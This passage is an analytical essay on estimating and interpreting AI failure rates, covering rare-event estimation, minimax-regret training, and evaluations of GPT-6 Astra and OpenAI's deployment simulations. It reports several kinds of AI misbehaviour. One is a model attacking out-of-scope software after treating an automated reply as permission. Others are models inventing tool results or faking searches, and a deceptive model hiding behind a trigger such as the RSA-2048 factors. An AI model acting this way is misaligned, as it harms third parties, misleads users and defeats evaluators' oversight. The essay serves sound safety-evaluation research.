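The probability of a catastrophe under a wide distribution does not estimate how often one will happen in use. It provides a bound if the evaluator knows M, but M is enormous for realistic text. An essay by a former researcher at the centre, also called *Low Probability Estimation*, distinguishes two purposes for the number. Developers could treat it as a real probability and use it to argue that a model is safe, which requires the deployment distribution. Or they could treat it as a score to push down in training, which requires only a distribution on which a bad model scores higher than a good one. A wide distribution suits the second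 purpose, so it could expose or remove some bad models without repairing the failure rate as a prediction.

### Estimating what sampling cannot reach

The Alignment Research Center hopes to calculate tiny probabilities by breaking a rare event into more common ones. Its *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that occurs only if a model's output has three properties at once. If the properties are independent and each has a probability of one in a million, the probability of catastrophe is 10^−18. Measuring that directly would take about 10^18 runs, but measuring each property separately would take about three million in total.

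The result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. The former researcher imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts, multiplying the three frequencies gives about 8 in 10^12. But people who write unkind prompts may also write untrue ones. If the three properties always occurred together, the true probability would be two in 10,000, 25 million times as high.

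Inspecting the model could not settle this, because the correlation exists in what people write. According to the essay, the centre holds that its method should pick up any correlation the model itself represents, and that evaluators do not need to know more than the model does. The essay accepts this as reasonable for detecting a model that plans a catastrophe. It is much less helpful for accidental misbehaviour, because a model usually has no information about how often its users will provoke it.

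*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a later account by another member of the Alignment Research Center, allows evaluators to learn about inputs by ordinary sampling, because nobody can work out from first principles how often people ask for help with homework instead of relationships. It argues that this sampling is safe because training may have shaped a model to deceive its evaluators, whereas nothing has shaped the world's data for that purpose. This is plausible for most user requests, but not for those from people trying to break the model. The account also acknowledges that the centre has spent very little time on real input distributions.

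#### The experiment with small language models

Wu and Hilton tested several methods on transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models. These transformers had one, two or four layers and roughly a million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The rare event was one particular token (a word or piece of a word), such as "tree", being the model's top choice for what comes next.

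The researchers used eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code that ended in a colon, and unconnected English words. Each token was independent of the others, so none of the distributions produced proper sentences. For each distribution, they chose 256 target tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these probabilities by plain sampling on the order of a billion inputs, so the smallest values are rather imprecise. The methods under test could use only the computation needed for about 65,000 model runs, with which plain sampling would almost always have returned zero.

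The first group of methods used importance sampling. One version raised the probability of each input token separately, according to how much that token tended to increase the model's score for the target. A second version took a random walk through whole inputs, swapping one token at a time, so it could find combinations of tokens that mattered together. It did better on the larger models, perhaps because their behaviour depends more on such combinations.

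The alternative was activation extrapolation, which runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a simple distribution to its internal values, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the target. In the best version, the researchers recorded the values in the model's last hidden layer for n inputs and split each record into two uncorrelated parts. They treated the parts as independent and combined every first part with every second part, which turned n real records into n² synthetic ones. With 65,000 records, this gives over four billion combinations, enough to register an event with a probability of one in a billion. A sorting trick avoids checking them one by one.

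Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, and activation extrapolation came second. Both did much better than the simplest baseline, which fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. That baseline was barely better than guessing the same number every time. Before scoring the estimates, the researchers adjusted them with a curve fitted to known true probabilities, partly because an estimate of zero would have received an infinite penalty. An evaluator who didn't know any true probabilities would have to use the raw estimates, which would be less accurate than the scores suggest.

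The result is awkward for the centre, which had hoped to show the value of looking inside the model. Its researchers still expect importance sampling to fail in the cases that worry them most, because it has to find actual inputs that cause the event. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code that is easy to compute. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. Inputs that produce a token such as "tree" are much easier to find, since small changes to the input can raise the token's score step by step, but this might not work for a deceptive model's trigger.

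The former researcher doubts that any method will work on realistic behaviour. The essay's example is the chance that a chatbot will respond to ten random dictionary words with at least 100 words that end in a particular death threat. The author sees no way to add up the probabilities of the unlikely routes to that ending because there are so many. The rare events in the experiment involved only one token. Wu and Hilton's centre lists this and the independent inputs among the main limitations.

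The Alignment Research Center has since made progress on simpler networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that estimates a network's average output without running the network. The algorithm starts from a known distribution of inputs and calculates how the distribution of internal values changes from layer to layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With the computation needed for N samples, it also sometimes estimated the probability of rare events to within 30 percent, even for probabilities as low as one in 100·N, where sampling would nearly always return zero.

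However, these networks had random weights, and their inputs followed a standard normal distribution. The algorithm's approximations leave out the structure that a network gains in training. The centre hopes to record this structure as it forms and pass it to the algorithm as advice, but it has not yet shown how. Any agent with a proxy goal acquired that goal in training, so the method cannot yet handle such an agent.

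### Minimising the worst shortfall

*Competing with sampling* describes another use for these estimates, in which one program keeps changing the input distribution to make catastrophes more likely while training changes the model to make them less likely. This kind of contest does not require anyone to assign probabilities to scenarios. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who proved that an agent with a proxy goal can be nearly optimal in training, have studied such a contest for goal misgeneralization.

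Their measure is regret, the difference between the best return any policy could achieve in a scenario and the return that the agent's policy achieves there. Let G(π; Λ) be the average regret of policy π when scenarios come from distribution Λ. The minimax expected regret objective is to find the policy whose regret is smallest under the distribution that is worst for it:

minimise over π: the maximum over Λ of G(π; Λ)

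The adversary chooses Λ to maximize regret, which leads it toward distinguishing scenarios even though it doesn't know in advance what they are. If the mouse runs to the corner and ignores the cheese, its regret is high in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary will choose those mazes. An adversary that looked for low returns instead might get stuck on mazes where the cheese is walled off, from which the mouse can learn nothing. Regret in those mazes is zero because no policy could do better.

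Theorem 2 in the paper states that if a policy is within ε of the best possible value of this objective, its average return in deployment is within ε of the best achievable there. The theorem assumes that the agent can observe the whole scenario, so some policy does as well as possible in every scenario, and the best possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has an average regret of at most ε under every distribution, including the one in deployment. With ε at 0.01, the mouse would lose at most 0.01 in deployment, whereas the earlier theorem allowed a loss of more than 0.45 under ordinary training.

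In terms of failure rates, the agent is then at most ε above the lowest achievable rate, whatever mixture of scenarios it meets. This resembles the upper limit that the worst condition in an operational design domain sets on a failure rate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also show that the guarantee still holds in a weaker form under looser assumptions. The bound loosens in proportion to how far the adversary falls short of perfect, and it has to allow for unavoidable regret if the agent cannot see the whole scenario.

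#### What happened in the mazes

In practice, training can only approximate this objective. The researchers compared ordinary training, on mazes drawn at random from a fixed distribution, with two methods that use an adversary. The first adversary draws mazes from the training distribution, adds those with the highest estimated regret for the agent to a collection, and trains the agent on that collection. The second, ACCEL, also makes random changes to mazes already in the collection.

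An adversary has to estimate regret, and the researchers tried two methods. One compared the agent's latest average return in a maze with its highest return there so far. The other used the maze's exact solution, which a program can compute for these small grids but not for most realistic tasks.

In the game where the cheese usually lies in the corner, ordinary training needed the cheese to lie elsewhere in 10 percent of mazes. Every method with an adversary succeeded at 1 percent, and some succeeded at lower shares. The strongest combination, ACCEL with exact regret, produced agents with the intended goal in all three games at every positive share tested, down to one in 100,000, a ten-thousandth of what ordinary training needed in two of the games. The adversaries did this by finding the rare distinguishing mazes and using them much more often.

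The other combinations all had a point below which they failed. When distinguishing mazes were very rare, the adversary seldom drew one, so it had few to use. The change was often gradual. The researchers tested agents on 122 versions of one maze that differed only in the position of the cheese, and found that better methods and larger shares of distinguishing mazes made an agent reach the cheese in more of these positions. A test with the cheese in only a few places could therefore mislead us about how well an agent had learned its goal.

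In the game with keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it estimated regret from the agent's own best result. Distinguishing levels have many keys and few chests, so the agent rarely achieved a high return by chance. Its best result was well below what was possible, so the estimated regret was too low and the adversary chose the wrong levels.

The same problem would be worse for someone testing a finished agent. If a mouse never reaches the cheese in a certain maze, its best result there is zero, so its estimated regret is also zero, and the maze looks the same as one with no solution. To search for mazes with high regret, an evaluator would need a separate solver or a second agent trained to do well in each maze. Even then, the search would find only the worst shortfall among the mazes it tried, which may not be the worst that exists.

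### When the space leaves out the shift

Theorem 2 covers every distribution over a specified set of scenarios, but it does not apply to scenarios outside that set. A wide input distribution has the same limitation. Critics can therefore object that widening P moves the problem, because someone still has to decide what the wider space contains. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that training can include distinguishing scenarios once the adversary has identified them, and that the reward is reliable in those scenarios. They do not assume that anyone knows the proxy goal in advance.

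They reply that developers can now train in a very wide range of situations, using simulators or models that generate whole environments. One of their experiments supports this. In most of their tests, ACCEL's changes to a maze never turned a non-distinguishing maze into a distinguishing one, so the method failed when the training distribution contained no distinguishing mazes. When the researchers allowed changes that could do so, ACCEL could prevent goal misgeneralization even in that case. They didn't have to specify which mazes mattered, only to let the position of the cheese vary.

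This is a much weaker requirement than predicting the proxy goal, and evaluators can often meet it by varying everything the simulator allows. But they can miss a variable nobody thought to include. In the coin game, an evaluator who varied only the coin's position could not tell whether an agent sought the end wall or moved right.

A deceptive model makes the problem harder because it could choose its own trigger. *Low Probability Estimation* repeats Paul Christiano's example of a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number too large for anyone to factor today. Computers will probably be able to factor it eventually, and the model can check the answer by multiplying. An evaluator who guessed a 1,024-bit factor at random would be right about once in 10^308 tries. The wide distribution gives the trigger some weight, as the proposal requires, but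 so little that even a tiny error in the estimate would hide it.

Hilton mentions that defining the distribution implicitly might get around such cases. An evaluator could specify "inputs whose hash begins with a long string of zeros" without being able to produce one, and a good enough algorithm might still estimate the probability of catastrophe over those inputs. The evaluator could likewise specify messages that contain the factors of RSA-2048. They would not have to compute the trigger, but they would have to have already thought of RSA-2048, and a model could use any of countless other puzzles.

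The centre's more ambitious reply is that evaluators need to understand future inputs only as well as the model does. If a model expects an event and plans to act on it, that expectation must be stored somewhere in the model, and the estimate should account for it. The former researcher objects that this gives up the original method. A model that plans its betrayal has some belief about when the signal will come, and extracting that belief is much like extracting any other belief the model conceals. Spreading probabilities over a distribution of inputs does not help to find this information, which is in the model's planning. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about honest answers does not rule out success, because it applies to training that depends only on behaviour, and the centre wants to examine the model's internals. The former researcher knew of no proposed solution to the RSA-2048 case.

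## Which part of a failure rate belongs to the agent

People who defend a failure rate for stated conditions, people who distrust it and people who want to widen the operating distribution P all use the same formula, p = Σ P(x) · f(x). With the agent's settings fixed, f(x) describes how often the agent fails in scenario x. The average failure rate p depends on both the agent and P, so it can change even when the agent doesn't. For example, the warehouse robot's failure rate rose about sixfold between warehouse A and warehouse B, although the robot was the same.

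Although each value f(x) refers to a scenario, the whole function f, which gives a failure probability for every scenario, stays the same when the robot moves from one warehouse to another. Similarly, each entry in a table of a car's stopping distances refers to a speed, but the table as a whole describes the car. The car's average stopping distance over a year depends on both the table and how fast the owner drives.

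A table that left out the road surface would partly describe the roads the car was tested on. Similarly, f(x) is an average over whatever the scenario x leaves open. The robot's figure of 0.2 for "wet floor" averages over shallow and deep puddles, weighted by how often each came up in testing. For f(x) to reflect only the agent's own random choices, x has to specify everything else, including how the surroundings will respond to each action. This is nearly impossible for a robot, but much easier for a language model that only answers questions, because its entire input is text.

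### Fixing the prompt

A language model usually chooses each token at random, using probabilities that it computes from the text so far. The same prompt can therefore produce thousands of harmless answers and then a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate how likely a harmful answer is for any single prompt. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model responds to prompt x with answer y, and let Φ(y) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. They estimate

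f(x) = Σ π(y | x) · Φ(y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. The formula contains no distribution over prompts.

Harmful answers are rare, so the researchers use importance sampling, drawing samples from unsafe versions of the model. On tests of misuse and misalignment, this method matched plain sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimate the same kind of quantity for events as rare as one in a billion. They train a copy of the model to produce the event more often, and they don't need any examples of the event to start. Their method was far more efficient than plain sampling for the rarest events they could check. However, they tested it on two fairly small models, and an event such as the appearance of a particular token is much simpler than an agent deleting a company's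 database. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use only the original model. They sample from it and periodically shift effort toward unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the event.

The main benefit of fixing the prompt is that nobody has to guess P. In the driving studies, the numerator of every weight was a distribution that the researchers had partly set by hand. Here it is the model's own probability for an answer, which a program can calculate exactly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes this work as complementary to Wu and Hilton's. All the probability in the estimates by Angell and colleagues comes from the model, whereas in Wu and Hilton's it all came from the input distribution, because they looked only at the model's top choice for the next token,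 which is fixed once the input is fixed.

Such a figure is also easy to use. If a model responds harmfully to a certain prompt once in 10,000 times, and people send exactly that prompt a million times a day, they will get about 100 harmful answers a day. This holds whoever the users are and whatever else they ask, as long as the model and its settings stay the same.

But the figure covers only one prompt. The agent in the coin game has a low f(x) on levels with the coin at the far end, but we can't infer from these values how often it fails on levels with the coin elsewhere. Much smaller changes to an input can matter too, and Angell and colleagues find that their estimates can reveal how sensitive a model is to them. They also find that the estimates can predict risks in deployment, but calculating a product's overall rate from them would again require P, in this case how often users send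 each prompt. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that deployment risk may average over inputs, and say they fix the input to isolate the problem of finding rare outputs.

For an agent that uses tools, a prompt specifies only the beginning of the scenario. The agent then reads web pages, error messages and replies from other people. Two evaluators could give the same agent the same prompt and get different failure rates if only one of them provided a simulated colleague who answered questions.

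### Propensities, reference classes and fragile glasses

Philosophers of probability have long disagreed about what a probability is a property of. Only some of their answers allow us to say "this agent has a failure rate of p".

In *The Propensity Interpretation of Probability* (1959), Karl Popper imagined a long series of throws with a loaded die that shows a six a quarter of the time, with a few throws of a fair die mixed in. The chance of a six on each fair throw is one in six, even though a quarter of the results in the series are sixes. Popper concluded that a probability depends on the conditions that generate a result, and he called it a propensity of the whole experimental arrangement rather than of the die. Without gravity, for example, the weight inside a loaded die would make no difference to how it tumbles.

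On Popper's account, the failure rate p in a simulated test belongs to the whole arrangement, which includes the agent, the failure test and the program that draws scenarios from P. A customer who puts the agent to work creates another arrangement, whose propensity to fail might be higher or lower. Popper's view therefore doesn't support attributing p to the agent alone.

The reference class problem also leads to a similar result. Suppose a 50-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons wants to know his chance of living to 80. Statisticians might have different figures for 50-year-old men, smokers and marathon runners, and he belongs to all three groups. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, Alan Hájek (2007) argues that the problem affects other interpretations of probability as well as the frequency interpretation. It affects propensities, for example, because one event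 can fall under several descriptions of the arrangement that produced it. Hájek proposes that we treat conditional probabilities as basic. The chance of reaching 80 given that someone is a 50-year-old smoker can be definite even if the man has no single unconditional chance of reaching 80.

Likewise, the failure rate that applies to the robot's next trip depends on how we classify the trip. It is in warehouse A, where the rate is 0.38 percent, but it may also be on a wet floor, where the rate is 20 percent. On Hájek's view, the rate has a definite value only under a stated condition, so a complete statement would be "0.38 percent, given the mix of trips in warehouse A."

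The idea of a disposition comes closest to supporting the shorter sentence. A glass is fragile even while it stands untouched in a cupboard. We attribute the fragility to the glass, but we have to mention conditions, such as someone dropping it, to explain what we mean. In *On Linking Dispositions and Conditionals*, David Manley and Ryan Wasserman (2008) propose that an object is disposed to break when dropped if it would break in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of dropping. A concrete block that breaks only when it lands on one weak corner at a particular angle is not fragile, because it survives nearly all drops.

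A proportion needs a range of cases and some way of weighting them. This causes little trouble when we call a glass fragile, because most people have roughly the same household accidents in mind, and "fragile" is vague enough that small differences don't matter. But a failure rate is a precise number that changes whenever the weighting changes. So the idea of a disposition supports "this robot tends to drop boxes on wet floors" and a statement of f(x) for a particular floor. It would support "this robot has a failure rate of 0.38 percent" only if everyone assumed the same standard set of trips.

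Some products do have such a standard. Official fuel consumption figures for cars come from a prescribed driving cycle, and people quote them as facts about the car. This does little harm as long as buyers use the figures to compare cars on that cycle, although many drivers use more fuel than the label suggests. If evaluators agreed on a standard P for, say, invoice-processing agents, a failure rate could become a similarly convenient label. For general-purpose agents, it is hard to see what the standard set of tasks would be.

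### The 29.2 percent figure

In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published results for OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra. AISI gave Astra a cybersecurity evaluation and checked whether it would attack software projects outside the task's scope. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

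In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), Astra attacked only simulated systems. The institute used Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the entire environment. It switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block such attacks, to measure what the model attempts when nothing blocks it.

Mark Johnston's *How to Speak of the Colors* (1992) describes a fragile glass packed so well that it would survive a knock. The glass is still fragile, but the packing masks its fragility. Classifiers can similarly mask a model's disposition, so AISI removed them to try to measure it, which is a sensible way to study the model. But for people who use the product with its safeguards on, 29.2 percent would probably be too high an estimate, even in the same scenarios.

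The measured failure rate also depends on the choice of scenarios. AISI designed the test after several incidents in which AI systems had attacked outside targets during cyber evaluations, and it concluded that information from past incidents is valuable for this kind of testing. The scenarios therefore resemble draws from an importance sampling proposal in which failures are common. AISI had no weights to convert the result into a failure rate for ordinary use, and it did not claim to estimate one.

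Some of the rate also depends on the simulated environment's replies. Constantin reports that Astra often asked for permission before attacking and always received an automated message telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as a yes, even after noting that no human had written it. Astra chose to ask and to interpret the reply this way, but AISI chose the reply. A supervisor who answered "no" might have prevented many of these attacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the earlier models never asked.

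The wording of the task had a large effect too. AISI took the ten scenarios most likely to trigger the behaviour and told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. Completed attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. If AISI chose the ten scenarios based on those same 26 attacks, part of the drop could be chance, because scenarios that happened to have unusually many attacks were more likely to be chosen. But chance could only explain a drop toward the overall average of 29 percent, and the rate fell to about 8 percent.

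AISI's title and the one-line summary in its list of posts both limit the claim to simulations. Neither mentions the classifiers, which the post explains early on. In the news coverage, both titles of Constantin's article mention simulation. Help Net Security's headline does not, and neither does Gooding's (2026) *New AISI Report Details How GPT-6 Astra Turned CTF Challenges Into Supply Chain Attacks*, although that article's short description refers to "simulated open source projects". Punto Informatico's headline, *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* ("GPT-6 Astra can carry out supply chain attacks"), presents the result as a general claim about what the model can do. Help Net Security and Punto Informatico both give the main conditions in their articles, so their headlines would mislead only people who read no further.

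Help Net Security's phrase "despite being told not to" best fits the runs with plainer instructions, but attacks were much less common in those runs. The phrase has some basis in the other runs too, since Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports AISI's finding that Astra often recognised the limits of the task in its reasoning and went beyond them anyway.

The chance that Astra will attack a third party when it gets a security task is therefore probably lower than 29.2 percent, perhaps by a large factor, but that does not show that the danger is negligible. AISI names simulation awareness as the test's main limitation, meaning that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. AISI still considers it possible that the model would attempt such attacks outside a simulation. During one of AISI's own cyber evaluations, other agents took sustained,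 unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

### Other ways to misread a rate

Like a summary that drops the conditions, ranking agents by a single number turns a statement about an agent and P into a statement about the agent alone. In its system card for Astra, a document describing the model's safety tests, OpenAI wrote that "overall" the model is less prone than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety rules. In one evaluation, OpenAI simulated 54,218 tasks from its internal use of its coding agent, Codex. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for Sol.

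Astra had about half of Sol's rate on the Codex tasks and more than four times Sol's rate in AISI's scenarios. The results are compatible because the evaluators used different tasks and counted different failures. Even on the Codex tasks, Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials. Whether Astra is safer overall depends on the weight given to each kind of task and failure. OpenAI's safety overview makes a more careful claim that specifies the test setting. It says that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions in office work and web browsing.

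People can also wrongly assume that a narrow confidence interval accounts for uncertainty about P. AISI's experiment with the instructions shows how large the resulting error could be. With the original instructions, AISI found 26 attacks in 50 runs, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 39 to 65 percent. After AISI clarified the scope, the rate was 8 percent, far below that interval. If AISI had made 5,000 runs with the original instructions and found the same proportion of attacks, the interval would have narrowed to about 51 to 53 percent. That would have been an excellent estimate for those ten scenarios with the original wording, but a very poor one for the same scenarios with the scope described more clearly.

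Readers can mistake zero observed failures for proof that an agent does not fail. Help Net Security gives the rate of completed attacks for an older model, GPT-5.5, as "none", but Constantin adds that AISI tested this model on a smaller set. If that set had contained 50 runs, a number chosen only for illustration, the 95 percent upper bound on GPT-5.5's rate would be about 6 percent, close to the rate AISI measured for Sol.

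People can make the same mistake about a low failure count. Astra did well in some tests, but Socket points out that these findings show better behaviour in the settings tested, and that Astra might still go beyond its scope elsewhere. Astra often went beyond its scope in AISI's scenarios.

Finally, people may apply a rate measured in one setting to another. AISI later tested Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that both models broke in on every completed run. This attacker success rate, like a failure rate, is an average over a chosen setting, so it doesn't by itself show that these models can break into any well-defended company.

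Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the simulation was not a perfect copy of a working company network and that the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds in its abstract that the institute had disabled the models' safeguards, so the results do not reflect performance in public deployment. But Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The test might therefore overstate how hard it would be to attack a poorly defended company without a security team.

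### Comparing two agents under the same distribution

Someone who quotes AISI's two figures side by side has a good defence against most of these objections. If Astra and Sol faced the same distribution of scenarios, in the same simulator and with the same failure test, anything unrealistic about the scenarios affected both models. The difference between the rates must then come from the models. In symbols, for agents A and B,

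p_A − p_B = Σ P(x) · [f_A(x) − f_B(x)]

If the two agents had the same f(x) in every scenario, this difference would be zero under any P. So a difference too large to be chance shows that the agents differ in at least one scenario that P can produce. This finding is about the agents themselves, and it holds even if P is unrealistic. The same reasoning allowed Uesato and colleagues to choose the most reliable of 50 versions of their humanoid agent. It applies less well to GPT-5.5, because a smaller set of tests may also have had a different mix of scenarios.

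The defence fails when someone uses the difference to predict which agent will do better elsewhere, because P still determines how much each scenario counts. If agent A fails at least as often as agent B in every scenario, and more often in some, no choice of P can make A look safer. But if each agent is worse than the other in at least one scenario, either can have the lower average failure rate, depending on how P weights the scenarios. An evaluator can't tell which case holds from the averages p_A and p_B, and so has to compare the agents scenario by scenario.

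Whether Astra or Sol has the lower failure rate seems to depend on the mix of tasks. For a company with some tasks like OpenAI's Codex tasks and others like AISI's scenarios, Astra's failure rate is lower than Sol's if fewer than about one task in 320 resembles AISI's scenarios, and higher if the share is larger. This comparison counts a serious flag and a completed attack as equally bad. The invented example of an agent with a proxy goal has the same kind of reversal, although nobody has shown that Astra or Sol has such a goal.

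The calculation is rough. AISI had turned the classifiers off, and with them on, Astra might keep its advantage at a much higher share. But a completed supply-chain attack is probably far more harmful than most of the behaviour that OpenAI flagged, and giving it more weight for that reason would move the crossing point well below one in 320. A company that uses agents only for routine coding and a security firm that constantly gives them exercises like AISI's could therefore reasonably choose different models based on the same results.

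## Whether the conditions of use can be known in advance

A company that picks Astra or Sol according to its mix of tasks has to know that mix before choosing. The obvious way to estimate it is to look at how people used the previous model. In 2026, OpenAI researchers tested this approach by forecasting how often new models would misbehave and comparing the forecasts with what happened after release. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere tried to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test.

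### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) use a method they call deployment simulation. They take conversations between users and the model currently in service, pick users' messages at random, and delete everything after each one. The unreleased model then writes the next reply to the remaining text, called a prefix. A grader, another language model with fixed instructions, decides whether the reply shows a particular kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast. After release, the researchers apply the same grader to the new model's real replies.

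Each prefix is part of a scenario x, and the records of past use supply the distribution P, so nobody has to set it by hand. The records are in effect an uncategorized operational profile. The method simulates only one reply per conversation, so it leaves out how users react to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All were with the "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others concern deceiving the user, for example by inventing a tool's output.

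Williams and colleagues left out a good deal of traffic:

- users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving its models
- Temporary Chats, which users can choose for conversations they don't want kept in their history
- OpenAI employees and customers of ChatGPT Enterprise
- the API, through which other companies' software uses the models
- Codex
- all conversations with attached files

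The forecasts therefore describe ordinary chat by individual users. Much of the work people give agents runs through the API and Codex, where these results may not hold.

The researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. After seeing the GPT-5.4 outcomes, they found and corrected two errors, including a mistyped rate for GPT-5.2, and both corrections made the results less favourable to their method.

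### How the forecasts did

The researchers first tested whether the simulation could predict if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which OpenAI already used in its safety reports. This set covers nine of the disallowed-content categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of them, the observed rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts in 7. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation was right in four out of four cases and Challenging Prompts in two.

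The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* lists among its key points that the simulation predicted error trends correctly 92 percent of the time. The key point omits that this figure, 12 out of 13, covers only rates that changed by a factor of 1.5, and nobody knows before a release which rates those will be. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and the Challenging Prompts baseline 16 times. Among the 13 large changes, three of the baseline's six misses came from extremism, a category in which no model had failed any of the prompts, so the baseline could only predict a tie. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of the ten remaining comparisons and the baseline in seven.

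Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all forecasts, which is good for behaviours this rare. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much further off, as in these examples (all rates are per 100,000 replies).

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
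|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would do this was too low by a factor of 21. A forecast that simply reused GPT-5.2's rate would have been off by a factor of three.

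Williams and colleagues had predicted that their forecasts would beat this assumption of unchanged rates overall, and they did not. To score a forecast p against K flagged replies out of N, they used the loss

−[K · ln p + (N − K) · ln(1 − p)] / N

which is larger the less probable the forecast made the observed count. The simulation had the lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. A few categories decide that average. The simulation gained about as much on invented tool results as it lost on fabricated facts, and without calculator hacking the two methods would have been almost level.

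The simulation was more accurate than an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. It is therefore more useful for warning of a coming change than for replacing last month's figures, though its errors can cause false alarms.

The simulation did better in six of nine categories (p = 0.047) than a baseline that converted Challenging Prompts into rates using a curve fitted to earlier models. The researchers corrected this baseline after seeing the outcomes, so they say that nobody should treat the result as confirmatory.

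### Where the errors came from

A forecast could fail because people wrote different things to GPT-5.4 than they had written to GPT-5.2. It could also fail because the simulation did not reproduce the surroundings in which GPT-5.4 really ran. After the release, the researchers could separate these causes by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let r(A → B) be the rate when model A replies to prefixes from model B's deployment, and r(A) the rate observed in A's real use. Then

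r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The left-hand side is the forecast divided by the outcome. Only the prefixes differ in the first bracket, and only the environment differs in the second.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they sampled replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since fixed.

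What users wrote changed little from one model to the next, which supports using past records as P. The study is less conclusive about the other conditions of use. The web pages a model reads are part of the scenario, so a simulator that returns different pages changes the distribution, just as a change in users would. The study's "environment" error includes both poor imitation of tools, which affects the conditions of use, and mismatches in sampling software, which do not.

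Past records may also go out of date quickly. For the typical category, a model's misbehaviour rate varied more during its deployment than it changed when the next model arrived, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also revised the models' standing instructions during these periods, so users may not have caused the variation. The researchers drew prefixes from a long window of past traffic and now think the most recent traffic might have worked better.

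Tools matter most for agents, so the researchers ran a separate experiment on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI staff. An unreleased model acting on live systems might do the damage they wanted to forecast, so another language model simulated the tools' responses. This simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. A judge model then compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5 percent of the time when it had all of them, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

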